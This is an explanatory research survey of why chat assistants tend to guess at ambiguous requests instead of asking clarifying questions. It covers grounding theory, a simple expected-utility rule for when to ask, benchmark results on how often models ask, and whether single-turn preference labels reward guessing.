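# Why chat assistants guess instead of asking clarifying questions

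## What can an assistant do with an unclear request, and when is asking worth it?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests typed in ordinary language, using a large language model, a neural network that produces text a word or part of a word at a time. People leave a lot out of their requests. Context usually fills the gap, but sometimes two people type the same words and want different answers. Assistants mostly pick one interpretation of such a request and answer that. Researchers have offered several explanations for why, and since 2024 a number of groups have tried to train models to ask first.

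Take the question "Who won the football championship last year?" Someone in Dallas probably means the Super Bowl, and someone in Manchester probably means the Premier League. An assistant that knows nothing about the user has five broad options:

- It can guess: name the Super Bowl winner and stop there.
- It can guess and state the assumption, by adding that it took "football" to mean the American game.
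- It can over-answer, giving the winners in both sports so as to cover both readings.
- It can ask which sport the user has in mind.
- It can decline to answer.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) also uses "football" as its opening example. Given an ambiguous question about football, GPT-4 and Gemini both assumed one meaning. The paper presents two possible clarifying questions alongside those replies, and only one distinguishes between the meanings. So asking a question doesn't guarantee that the assistant will find out what the user meant.

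Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, sort replies in much the same way, but usefully distinguish clarifying, which is asking up to three questions, from interrogation, which is asking more. Interrogation could in principle establish exactly what the user wants, but no sensible user would sit through it. They call over-answering "hedging", which means giving many answers, each conditional on something the assistant doesn't know. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, use a broader category that includes any reply containing more than the user reasonably asked for. In their example, the user says "Write a story," and a model over-answers if it explains how to plan a story and then adds a sample, while asking whether the user wants a story or a plan for one counts as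 a clarifying question.

### Underspecified requests and common ground

An underspecified request leaves out something the answer depends on. Herlihy and colleagues define it in terms of probability, calling a request underspecified if its wording leaves the user's goal uncertain. Strictly applied, that definition covers almost every request, so they also grade the gap by how much it matters. A gap is critical if it makes a good answer hard to give, and minor if a good answer is still possible. For example, their classifier marked a request for places to park near 72nd Street as critical. The request doesn't specify the city, the length of the stay or what the driver is willing to pay.

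Speakers often need each other's help to make a request clear, so it would be wrong to treat unclear requests as carelessness. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) describe conversation as joint work on common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the participants share and know they share. They call adding to it grounding. In one recorded exchange, a man they call Alan asks a woman they call Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan hadn't really asked his question until Barbara had checked it. The two needed to understand each other only well enough "for current purposes".

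Clark and Brennan add that people try to minimize their combined effort. A speaker who isn't sure what the listener knows may do better to say something rough and let the listener help than to work out a perfect sentence alone. So vague requests are reasonable if the listener helps. But each extra turn also adds to the combined effort, so the same principle counts against needless questions.

Speakers also take a fitting reply as evidence that the listener understood them. This works well as long as the reply shows how the listener interpreted the request. A user who asks for colleges in Rochester and gets only a list of names may not notice that the colleges are in the wrong state.

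Grounding acts are conversational moves that build or check shared understanding, and a clarifying question is one of them. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, define a clarifying question as one that asks for information missing from the context. For a chat assistant, the definition can be narrowed to a question it asks before answering to find out which meaning the user intends. A follow-up question is different because the asker assumes they understood the earlier message and asks for more.

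*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) illustrates clarification and follow-up questions with conversations between people. When a student says she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor", her teacher asks for clarification: "Oh, like a head girl?" Someone whose friends are upset that she is changing jobs gets a follow-up question from a listener who has evidently understood the situation: "Are you happy about the new position?" The paper also describes a test from earlier work by Benotti and Blackburn, which is to put "O.K." in front of the question. "O.K. Are you happy about the new position?" sounds natural, while "O.K. Do you mean a head girl?" sounds odd, which is a sign that the question asks for clarification.

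Anyone counting clarifying questions has to distinguish them from the offers of more detail that assistants often put at the end of a reply, which are phrased as questions but resolve nothing about the original request. This distinction is hard to apply. In the 2025 study of human-assistant conversations, much of the early disagreement among the three annotators was about it. *Grounding Gaps* reports that when GPT-4 labeled clarifying questions without worked examples, it scored 0.40 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. With examples in the prompt, it scored 0.85.

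### How developers make an assistant

Developers build a chat assistant in stages, and each stage could affect how it treats an unclear request. They start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but doesn't consistently answer people. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it to do so by having it imitate suitable responses to example requests. If none of those responses includes a clarifying question, the model has no examples of asking to imitate.

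Preference training comes next. The model produces two or more replies to the same prompt, and a person or another model marks which is better. The best-known way to use these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model to give higher scores to the kinds of reply that people preferred, then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

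Both methods depend on what the annotators saw. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which annotators read the conversation so far and rank candidates for the assistant's next message. The result is a single-turn label, a judgement of one message made without seeing what follows. For the football question, an annotator might compare the name of a Super Bowl winner with "Do you mean American football or soccer?" but would not see what the assistant would have said after the user replied.

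### Asking as a decision under uncertainty

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) treated the choice between acting and asking as a problem in decision theory. The software it described estimated the probability that it had understood the speaker, calculated the expected utility of each possible response (the value of every outcome weighted by its probability), and chose the response with the highest expected utility. Paek and Horvitz tried it in a prototype receptionist for Microsoft's corporate campus.

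A visitor tells the receptionist program that he is there to see Fred Smith and asks it to contact him. The speech recognizer garbles part of the sentence, but the goal is still clear enough, so the program says it will call Fred Smith right away. Another visitor mentions a friend on the third floor and wonders aloud whether to phone him. This time the recognition is poor and the most likely goal has a probability of only about one half, so the program asks the visitor to repeat the request. In both cases, Paek and Horvitz want the program to weigh the trouble of asking now against the trouble of sorting out a misunderstanding later, rather than aim for certainty.

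Their framework also covers which question to ask, using the value of information, which is how much the answer would improve the best decision on average. Rao and Daumé applied a version of this idea to technical help forums. They score a question by how useful the post would be with each possible answer added, averaged according to how probable each answer is. Suppose someone asks for help configuring environment variables on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the poster can answer it and the answer is likely to help. Asking for the make of the wifi card is less useful because the answer, though easy to give, is probably irrelevant. Asking whether the poster runs one particular release on one particular kernel is too narrow because a "no" would rule out very little.

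There is seldom a single right clarifying question. Rao and Daumé gave ten experts 500 posts, each with ten candidate questions. Two experts judged each post, and they barely agreed on which question was best (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the question one expert called best was nearly always at least acceptable to the other (0.87).

The Rao and Daumé score ranks possible questions but doesn't determine whether to ask one at all. To decide that, the assistant also needs to estimate how useful an immediate answer would be and how much a question would inconvenience the user. A question can reduce uncertainty and still be useless if every possible reply would lead to the same answer.

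### Working out when to ask

A simple set of payoffs is enough to show how the pieces fit. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer −1, and let each question cost c. Write p for the chance that the assistant's best guess is right. Guessing is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), which comes to 2p − 1. Write q for the chance of being right after the user has replied. Asking is worth 2q − 1 − c. The second quantity is larger than the first when

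q − p > c/2.

The assistant should ask when the reply would raise the chance of a right answer by more than half of c, the penalty for asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses these payoffs, with c at 0.1, in a game where an assistant has to work out which item in a shop a customer means. Three cases with the same penalty show how the rule works.

| Case | p | q | Value of guessing | Value of asking |
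|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely readings, and the reply settles it | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |
| One reading is 97% likely, and the reply settles it | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| The model makes poor use of the reply | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The football question with no other clues is close to the first case, where asking is clearly better than guessing. In the second case, asking isn't worth the user's effort, because the reply would change the answer only three times in a hundred. Asking isn't worth it in the third case either, because the reply raises the assistant's chance of being right by only two percentage points. This is true even though the assistant is nearly as unsure as in the first case and a person in its place would certainly ask. A weak model can therefore be right to guess when it would make little use of the reply.

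The number of possible readings also matters. With four equally likely readings, a guess is right a quarter of the time and is worth −0.5 on average. Asking a yes-or-no question that rules out two of them, then guessing, raises the value to −0.1. Asking a second question that identifies the intended reading raises it to 0.8.

The decision depends so heavily on c that relying on any one value would be unwise. If the user's reply always resolves the ambiguity, then at c = 0.1 the assistant should ask unless it is at least 95% sure, so it would ask often. At c = 0.5 the threshold drops to 75%. A larger penalty for mistakes raises the threshold. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 9 instead of 1, as it might be for advice about a drug dose, guessing at 97% confidence would be worth only 0.70. Asking would still be worth 0.90 at c = 0.1, so it would be better.

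In a chat, the user can often correct a wrong answer, but the payoffs so far treat it as final. Suppose a correction lowers the payoff by 0.1, the same as answering a question does, and the assistant then gets it right. With two equally likely readings, a guess is worth 1 if right and 0.9 if wrong, or 0.95 on average, compared with 0.90 for asking. This is the argument for guessing and stating the assumption. It depends on the user noticing the error and being able to read and discard the wrong answer quickly. If reading and correcting it lowers the payoff by 0.3, a guess is worth only 0.85 on average, and asking is better.

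Answering every possible reading of a request also has a drawback, because the user has to read more. Herlihy and colleagues use the length of a reply as a rough measure of the effort it demands. In their example, a user asks whether an outfit suits that evening's event. An assistant can cover weddings, interviews and funerals, but the user then has to find the advice that applies. Suppose a reply with only the right answer is worth 1, and each unwanted answer lowers that by 0.05. Covering two readings is then worth 0.95 and covering ten is worth 0.55, while asking one question that resolves the ambiguity is worth 0.90 in either case. Naming two champions is therefore a good reply to the football question, but for the outfit, asking about the event is better than writing a long conditional essay.

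OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out a similar comparison in words. The assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and look for the missing facts in the context or through a search before asking the user. Three of the examples largely match the arithmetic. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction; OpenAI counts asking "New York or Minnesota?" as a violation. When a user asks for the roster of the Giants, a name shared by teams in San Francisco, New York and Tokyo, the assistant may ask which team or give a comprehensive answer. When a user wants a Valentine's Day card for their husband, the assistant should ask for details, since a completely generic card would hardly help.

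In its Model Spec, OpenAI generally advises that the assistant should typically make an attempt and mention what further information would improve it, unless a mistake would have serious consequences or the task is too ambiguous. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target and doesn't claim that the company's models already meet it. OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention clarifying questions.

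### Where the rule can go wrong

A model that can ask questions can do worse than one that never asks. Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on their shop game without restricting its responses. It scored 0.486 per episode, while a version that never asked scored 0.584, partly because about two thirds of the references were already clear. The unrestricted model asked something in 51.9% of the episodes that needed no question and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to put an item in the cart or help with something else, so each lowered the score by 0.1 without clarifying the request.

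The prompt hadn't told the model that it needed to identify the item or that it was allowed to ask, so the result shows what the model does by default more than what it can do. After the researchers trained the model to imitate a perfect questioner, it scored 0.938. That is a large gain, but the game is easier than real conversation because the model sees a list of the candidate items and a scripted customer always answers exactly.

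An ordinary chat assistant has no such list and no given values for p, q or c. If it sets p too high, treating an even split as a near certainty, it will guess on the football question every time, and the rule will appear to support the guess. The value of q depends on whether the question is well aimed, the user knows the answer, and the model uses the reply well. A failure in any of these makes asking look worse than it could be. The value of c varies between users, and if a developer sets it too low, the assistant will over-ask, questioning users about requests that were already clear or asking for details that couldn't improve the answer.

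Most assistants don't work through a calculation like this before replying. Their tendency to ask or guess comes largely from training, including labels that annotators assign to single turns. These annotators can see that a question delays the answer, but they have to imagine how it would improve that answer. For this reason, both Herlihy's group and Zhang's suspect that single-turn labels undervalue asking.

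## How often do assistants ask when they should?

In ordinary use, chat assistants ask very few clarifying questions. That isn't necessarily a fault, because many requests don't need one. Researchers have therefore looked for something to compare the rate with. Some put a model in a person's place partway through a conversation and compare what the two write next. Others count how often users have to correct a reply, and others remove information from a request and check whether the model asks for it. The results mostly show that assistants seldom ask unless something prompts them to. It is harder to say how often they should ask, partly because people often guess too.

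### The same conversation, continued by a person and by a model

*Grounding Gaps*, by Shaikh and colleagues, made the first measurement by comparing messages from people with messages GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote in their place. The researchers used 100 conversations from each of three collections: crowdworkers giving emotional support, teachers chatting with learners of English, and people persuading someone to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and a short instruction, such as to roleplay a therapist, and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labeled the grounding acts in the human and GPT-3.5 messages. Since the person and the model had the same history, the conversation itself can't explain a difference between them.

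The simplest measure is the base rate, the share of messages that contain a given act. It doesn't show whether the model asks at sensible moments, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how much the person and the model agree, beyond chance, on whether to ask at each turn. Suppose that over 20 turns a teacher asks for clarification at turns 4 and 15, and a model asks at turns 7 and 12. Both have a base rate of 10%. They match on 16 of the 20 turns, or 80%, but neither asks at any of those 16. Two speakers who each asked at random 10% of the time would match on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In this example it is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance. A model that asked at every turn would get a kappa of 0.

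Both measures were low for clarifying questions:

| Conversations | Messages in which people asked for clarification | Messages in which GPT-3.5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.05% | 0% |
| Teaching | 3.77% | 0.57% |
| Persuasion | 0.28% | 0% |

Kappa averaged 0.002, so the few questions GPT-3.5 asked had almost no relation to where people had asked theirs. GPT-4, tested on the emotional support conversations, asked questions in 0.35% of messages and agreed with people no better on where to ask them.

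The paper's best-known figure is that GPT-3.5 was 77.5% less likely than people to produce a grounding act. That matches the average of three drops: 64.3% for follow-up questions, 83.4% for acknowledgements, and 84.8% for clarifying questions in the teaching conversations. The drop in acknowledgements depends partly on the counting rule, because a message counted only if it did nothing else, as when a person types "I see". A model's long reply that opens with "I understand" was therefore left out. This rule doesn't affect the clarification gap, but that gap rests on few cases. The supporters wrote at most about 1,100 messages, and 3.05% of those is only about 30 clarifying questions.

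The researchers also tried a prompt written to narrow the gap. GPT-3.5 then asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its support messages, well above the human rate of 27.9%. Clarifying questions rose only to 1.2%, and they still came at the wrong moments, with a kappa just below zero.

### What chat logs show

Playing a therapist is unlike most of what people ask a chat assistant to do. *Navigating Rifts*, by Shaikh and colleagues, examines records of real use. One set is WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, whose users agreed to share them in return for free access. Another comes from Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, which also ran on OpenAI models. For comparison, the paper includes MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person plays the assistant and another plays the user. The percentages below are shares of either the assistants' turns or the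 users' turns.

| | AI assistant (WildChat and Bing Chat) | Person playing the assistant (MultiWOZ) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant over-answers | 45% | 5% |
| User asks for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rewords the request | 5% | 4% |

According to the paper's summary, language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but those humans were users asking about the assistant's output. People playing the assistant asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models, so the logs aren't evidence that AI assistants clarify less than a person would in the same job.

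MultiWOZ isn't a close match for open-ended chat, though. Its users have set tasks, such as finding a restaurant or a train, and Shaikh and colleagues note that the differences make direct comparison difficult. Its human assistants also asked far more follow-up questions relative to users. Users asked 1.7 times as many as assistants did in MultiWOZ, compared with 15.6 times as many in the AI logs. If a customer wants a restaurant, "Which part of town?" is arguably a follow-up rather than a clarifying question, because the request was already intelligible. But the assistant still gets the missing detail before recommending anywhere, so the 2% probably understates how much the human assistants checked.

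The difference is clearer in users' corrections, which made up 18% of their turns with AI assistants and 3% with human ones. Some users also gave up and started again. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. A WildChat user's first turn had a 12% chance of being a correction, a rewording or a restart, but a turn that came right after one of these had a 30% chance. That doesn't prove that an early misunderstanding causes later ones, since a difficult request may stay difficult whatever the assistant does.

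The rates for rare acts are also rough. GPT-4o-mini did the labeling, and the researchers checked its labels against their own on 108 messages. Only seven of those were clarifications, and GPT-4o-mini's F1 score for clarifications was 0.67.

### A test built from users' next moves

A correction doesn't show that the assistant should have asked, since guessing first sometimes takes less effort. Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat, to test models on requests where asking seemed necessary. They trained a small model to predict the user's next move from the opening message alone, without the assistant's reply. They reasoned that if users tend to correct the assistant whatever it says, the request itself must have left too much out.

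The prediction is difficult. The trained model scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the researchers kept only messages it classified correctly and with high confidence. To pass, an assistant must ask a clarifying question where users tended to correct or query the reply, ask a follow-up question where they tended to build on it, and ask neither where they did none of these.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23.2% accuracy. Shaikh and colleagues compare this with the 33% that random choice would give, but an assistant that never asks anything is a more telling baseline. It would score 24%, because 139 of the 578 test messages need no question. The seven models behaved almost exactly like that assistant, and were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and about 2% of the rest. The highest score on any group that called for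 a question was 8.2%, by o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

The 2% probably makes the models look worse than they are, because some of the messages don't clearly call for a question. "I need to remove a heart" does, since the user could be editing a picture or asking about surgery. But in RIFTS, a clarifying question is also the correct response to "What causes tailbone pain?", which an assistant could reasonably answer with a list of common causes. The same is true of a request to predict a soccer match, where the model's real problem was that it had no current information.

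The models could ask when instructed to. The researchers used their prediction model to decide when to add an instruction to ask, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, then scored 54.5%, twice as high as any of the others. The test was favorable because a predictor of the same kind had selected the messages. Still, the result suggests that the original scores reflected the models' habits more than an inability to write a question.

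### People guess too

People often don't ask when something is unclear, though comparisons between assistants and people assume that they do. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied pairs of people building structures in a world like the video game Minecraft. An "architect" who can see the target structure gives instructions, and a "builder" places the blocks. In 100 of these conversations, experts had marked phrases that could refer to more than one thing.

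Builders almost never asked about those phrases. In one case, the architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder went ahead without asking, then had to make extensive changes. Given the same conversation up to that point, a language model asked whether to mirror the blocks across a particular plane. For 16 ambiguous references to objects in the world, the human builders asked no relevant questions, while Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model, asked five.

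The result shows that a model told to look for ambiguities can sometimes detect one that a person passes over. The prompt told the models to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, and the required output format had a space for one. The human builders were given no such instruction, so the result doesn't show that models are more inclined to ask than people are.

The builders asked 182 clarifying questions, mostly about missing details such as which color to use or which way a row should point. With six colors available, a blind guess would usually be wrong. When they had a plausible interpretation, they tended to build first and then ask "like that?", because a misplaced block is easy to remove. A chat assistant that guesses and states its assumption is doing something similar, which works as long as it can recover from a wrong guess.

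### What an early guess costs

Laban and Hayashi (2025) report in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that models recover poorly. They split complete requests into pieces they call shards. One request is an arithmetic problem about a boy making snowballs. The first shard is only the question of how long until he is ready for a snowball fight, and later shards add that he makes 20 an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one shard per message. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the shards run out.

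Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models on 600 such requests, covering programming, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic, table captions and document summaries. Scores were 39% lower on average than when the model got the whole request at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 out of 100 on programming and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The rewording explains little of the drop, because models kept 95% of their original performance when given all the shards as a list in a single message.

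Much of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers repeated each conversation ten times. A model's 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse attempts more than doubled.

They then sorted the conversations by when the model first offered a complete answer. They could do this only for programming and arithmetic, because on the other four tasks the models usually tried to answer right after the first message.

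| Point in the conversation at which the model first gave a full answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

Models scored more than twice as high when they waited until the last fifth of the conversation to answer as when they answered in the first fifth. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored higher when it first answered in the fourth fifth than in the last (66.4 against 50.2). Because the models chose when to answer, the early and late groups may differ in how hard their problems were.

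A variation on the experiment gives better evidence that the earlier exchange lowers scores. After an ordinary sharded conversation, the user restated every shard in one final message. Across four tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.6 with this restatement, up from 59.1 without it, but 90.9 when the same list was the first message. The remaining 14-point gap comes from having the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, in context. Laban and Hayashi also found that answers grew as conversations went on, ending up 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete request. They attribute this to models building on earlier attempts without dropping the assumptions in them.

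In the experiment, the simulated user supplies the next detail whether or not the model asks for it, so a model could do well just by waiting. The results are therefore more direct evidence of the harm of answering too soon than of the benefit of asking.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object to a different feature of the simulated user, its failure to correct the model's wrong assumptions. A model can then mistake the next detail for approval of what it has already said. They consider early guessing rational for a model whose training rewards helpfulness and often penalizes evasive replies. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between how a particular user expresses a goal and how a model trained for the average user interprets it.

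To test this, they added a second model, a mediator, which rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request and passes that to the assistant. It follows rules that another model drew up by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests. On four of the original tasks, the scores were:

| Model | Complete request | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
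| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovers more than half of the loss without any change to the assistant, which supports the claim that the models can do the tasks themselves. A conventional memory system, which stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them, raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only three points, so forgetting isn't the main cause of the loss.

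The evidence for a mismatch with individual users is weaker. The sample rules that Liu and colleagues print have little to do with how individual users speak. Under the first rule, the mediator collects the details the user has given and ignores the AI's responses. This addresses the assistant's reliance on its own earlier guesses, one of the causes Laban and Hayashi had proposed. Neither group tested having the assistant ask for the missing details at the start.

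### Newer models and the choice between asking and answering

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well ten models choose, at each turn, between asking a clarifying question and answering. It uses 1,020 ambiguous requests, many of them written by language models, and simulates six kinds of user replying to a clarifying question. If the user replies precisely or refuses to say more, the assistant should answer. If the reply is vague, contradictory, factually wrong or off the point, the assistant should ask again. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of the models.

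| Model | First request (should ask) | After a vague reply (should ask again) | After a precise reply (should answer) | After a refusal (should answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7 | 81.9 | 69.2 | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1 | 94.8 | 36.8 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 95.5 | 48.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.4 | 36.5 | 96.6 | 72.9 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models consistently ask too little, especially as a conversation gets longer. Their results only partly support this. Qwen2.5 7B does stop asking too early, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often asked when they shouldn't have. Claude asked again in 63% of the cases where the user had just given a precise reply, and Gemini asked again in 85% of the cases where the user had declined to say more.

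Much of the reported decline over longer conversations also seems to come from the scoring. OpenAI's o3 was right on 71.8% of first turns and, averaged over the six kinds of user, on 64.2% of second turns. Multiplying the two gives 46.1%, which is the second-turn score in the paper's breakdown by turn. For the other nine models, the same calculation comes within a percentage point of the reported score. The breakdown therefore appears to count a second turn as correct only if the first was too. A score calculated this way falls as conversations get longer, even if the model's choices get no worse.

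The first-turn scores are far above the 2% in chat logs, probably mainly because Luo and colleagues presented asking as one of two options. The requests were also all ambiguous, which accounts for some of the difference, but models hardly ever asked in RIFTS either, even on messages selected because they seemed to need it. Some of the answers counted as errors look sensible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to ask in response to 98% of requests with an unclear goal, such as "Help me write a report", but only 27% of those with an unclear scope, such as "Tell me about quantum computing", for which a short overview is a good reply.

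*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent measurement of what chat models do when they aren't offered the choice to ask a question. The researchers analyzed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and judged that more than half lacked critical information. They tested seven models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that fewer than 11% of the underspecified requests led to a question. Larger models did not do clearly better.

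The same researchers built VagueBench by removing parts of complete requests, so they know what is missing. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" first becomes a request to "work on" the article in five bullet points, and then just "Help me work on this article". VagueBench treats asking as the right response to every shortened version, which is reasonable for the article because the user might want a summary, a translation or an edit. But if over half of real requests lack something critical, an assistant that asked each time would question users about most of their requests. The people playing assistants in MultiWOZ asked for clarification in one turn out of fifty. The right rate for chat is presumably somewhere between the two, and the 11% alone doesn't show how many of the unasked questions would have been worth the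 user's time.

How often agents ask can vary widely between models from different makers. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents office tasks with incomplete instructions and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

There appears to be no published figure for how often the newest models, GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, ask clarifying questions in chat. The nearest evidence is from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for a user. GPT-6 Astra asked a question on 23.0% of the tasks that involved finding information and Claude Opus 5.5 on 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the whole test, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, and 53% concerned something the user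 had already said.

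## Does training on human preferences teach assistants to guess?

The best-known explanation for guessing is that preference training rewards it. An annotator giving a single-turn label can judge a complete answer but can't see the later response that a clarifying question would improve. The annotator therefore tends to choose the answer, even if it assumes one reading of the request, and training on many such labels teaches the model to answer instead of asking.

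Zhang and colleagues, in the 2024 paper with the football example, only "speculate" that single-turn labels cause assistants to guess, and Herlihy and colleagues call their own version a conjecture. In *Grounding Gaps*, Shaikh and colleagues similarly suggest that non-expert annotators differ in their opinions but, when looking at a single reply, can probably agree that it should be accurate, relevant and clear. These criteria favor replies that address the prompt immediately.

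### How a single-turn label could favor a guess

The earlier values for the football question (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a penalty of 0.1 for asking) show where a bias could come from. Asking is worth 0.90 and guessing 0, but the benefit of asking comes only after the user replies. An annotator who judges only the response on the screen would score the question at −0.1.

The guess's score depends on the annotator. Someone in Dallas would give the Super Bowl winner a 1 and prefer it to the question, while someone in Manchester would give it −1 and prefer the question, even under this short-sighted scoring. Single-turn labels therefore favor guessing if most annotators share the model's reading, but not if annotators are evenly split between the readings. They also favor guessing if annotators have no reading of their own because someone else wrote the request, since a person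 who never wanted to know about either sport has little reason to mark the Super Bowl winner wrong. In some datasets, annotators write the requests themselves, which should weaken the effect because they know what they meant.

Annotators could also look ahead, imagine the user's reply and the answer after it, and give the question its full 0.90. Whether they do may depend on their instructions. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open set of human preference labels, tell annotators to penalize short answers that miss important information and generally to prefer answers made clearer by relevant explanation. Someone who applied these rules literally would mark down a one-line question, though a thoughtful annotator might decide that they don't apply to questions.

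### The argument about short-sighted training

Herlihy and colleagues make the argument formally by comparing what the user wants with what training maximizes. The user has a goal, states only part of it in the request, and cares about how the whole conversation turns out. The best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing what the assistant says, would maximize

the average, over users, of U(goal, request, all the messages that follow),

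where U is the utility to the user. Training on single-turn labels approximately maximizes

the average, over requests in the lab, of U(goal, request, next message).

The second formula stops after one message, so a policy trained on it chooses the best immediate result, and a question produces no immediate result. The formula also averages over the goals that annotators have in mind, which may differ from those of real users. The paper cites earlier work by Singhal and colleagues in noting that annotators may like long, detailed replies more than users do. That preference would encourage over-answering as well as guessing.

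The argument depends on the labels measuring only immediate utility. If annotators judged each message by how well the conversation could go from there (its Q-value, in reinforcement learning terms), choosing the highest-scoring next message would also give the best conversation. The formulas describe what goes wrong if annotators are short-sighted, but finding out whether they are requires data.

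Herlihy and colleagues also estimated how often the problem arises. They had GPT-4 classify 600 English requests of at least three words, sampled from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chat conversations. It marked more than 23% as critically underspecified. That figure is uncertain because the classifier did badly in a test on artificial requests, where the researchers knew what was missing. It found only 14% of the 202 critically underspecified requests in that test, and about 1% of those about movies.

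This doesn't establish whether the true share is higher than 23%, because the artificial requests counted as critical if they revealed no more than one of the user's conditions. A request for a good comedy would meet that definition. GPT-4 may reasonably have considered many of the artificial requests answerable, so the test shows how little two definitions of "critical" can overlap.

GPT-4 asked clarifying questions and over-answered more often when more information was missing, but a direct answer was by far its most common response at every level of underspecification.

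To measure the benefit of asking, the researchers simulated users who wanted a movie that met several conditions but mentioned only some of them. If the assistant recommended movies immediately, the conversation ended, and its score was the average share of conditions that the recommendations met. If it asked first, it scored nothing on that turn, but a second model playing the user told it the conditions it had asked about. Asking first led to much better recommendations, especially when the original request was critically underspecified. The questions were also shorter than the immediate recommendations, so the user had less to read.

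When the assistant asked a question, an annotator who saw only the first turn of these conversations would have had no recommendation to give it credit for. But the simulation favors asking, because the simulated user never gets annoyed, leaves or gives an unhelpful reply. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that real users will vary in how willing they are to answer.

GPT-4 behaved differently when instructed to ask about important missing factors and otherwise answer directly. It asked a lot when requests were critically underspecified, often more than three questions at once, and mostly answered when nothing was missing. A vaguer instruction to consider whether it had enough information changed little.

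They also built a system that used past conversations to estimate how well each type of reply would eventually turn out, then told GPT-4 to give the most promising type. The system did slightly better than the prompt. Short-sighted labels lack these estimates, but developers can get them from the outcomes of whole conversations, as this system did, without asking annotators to look ahead.

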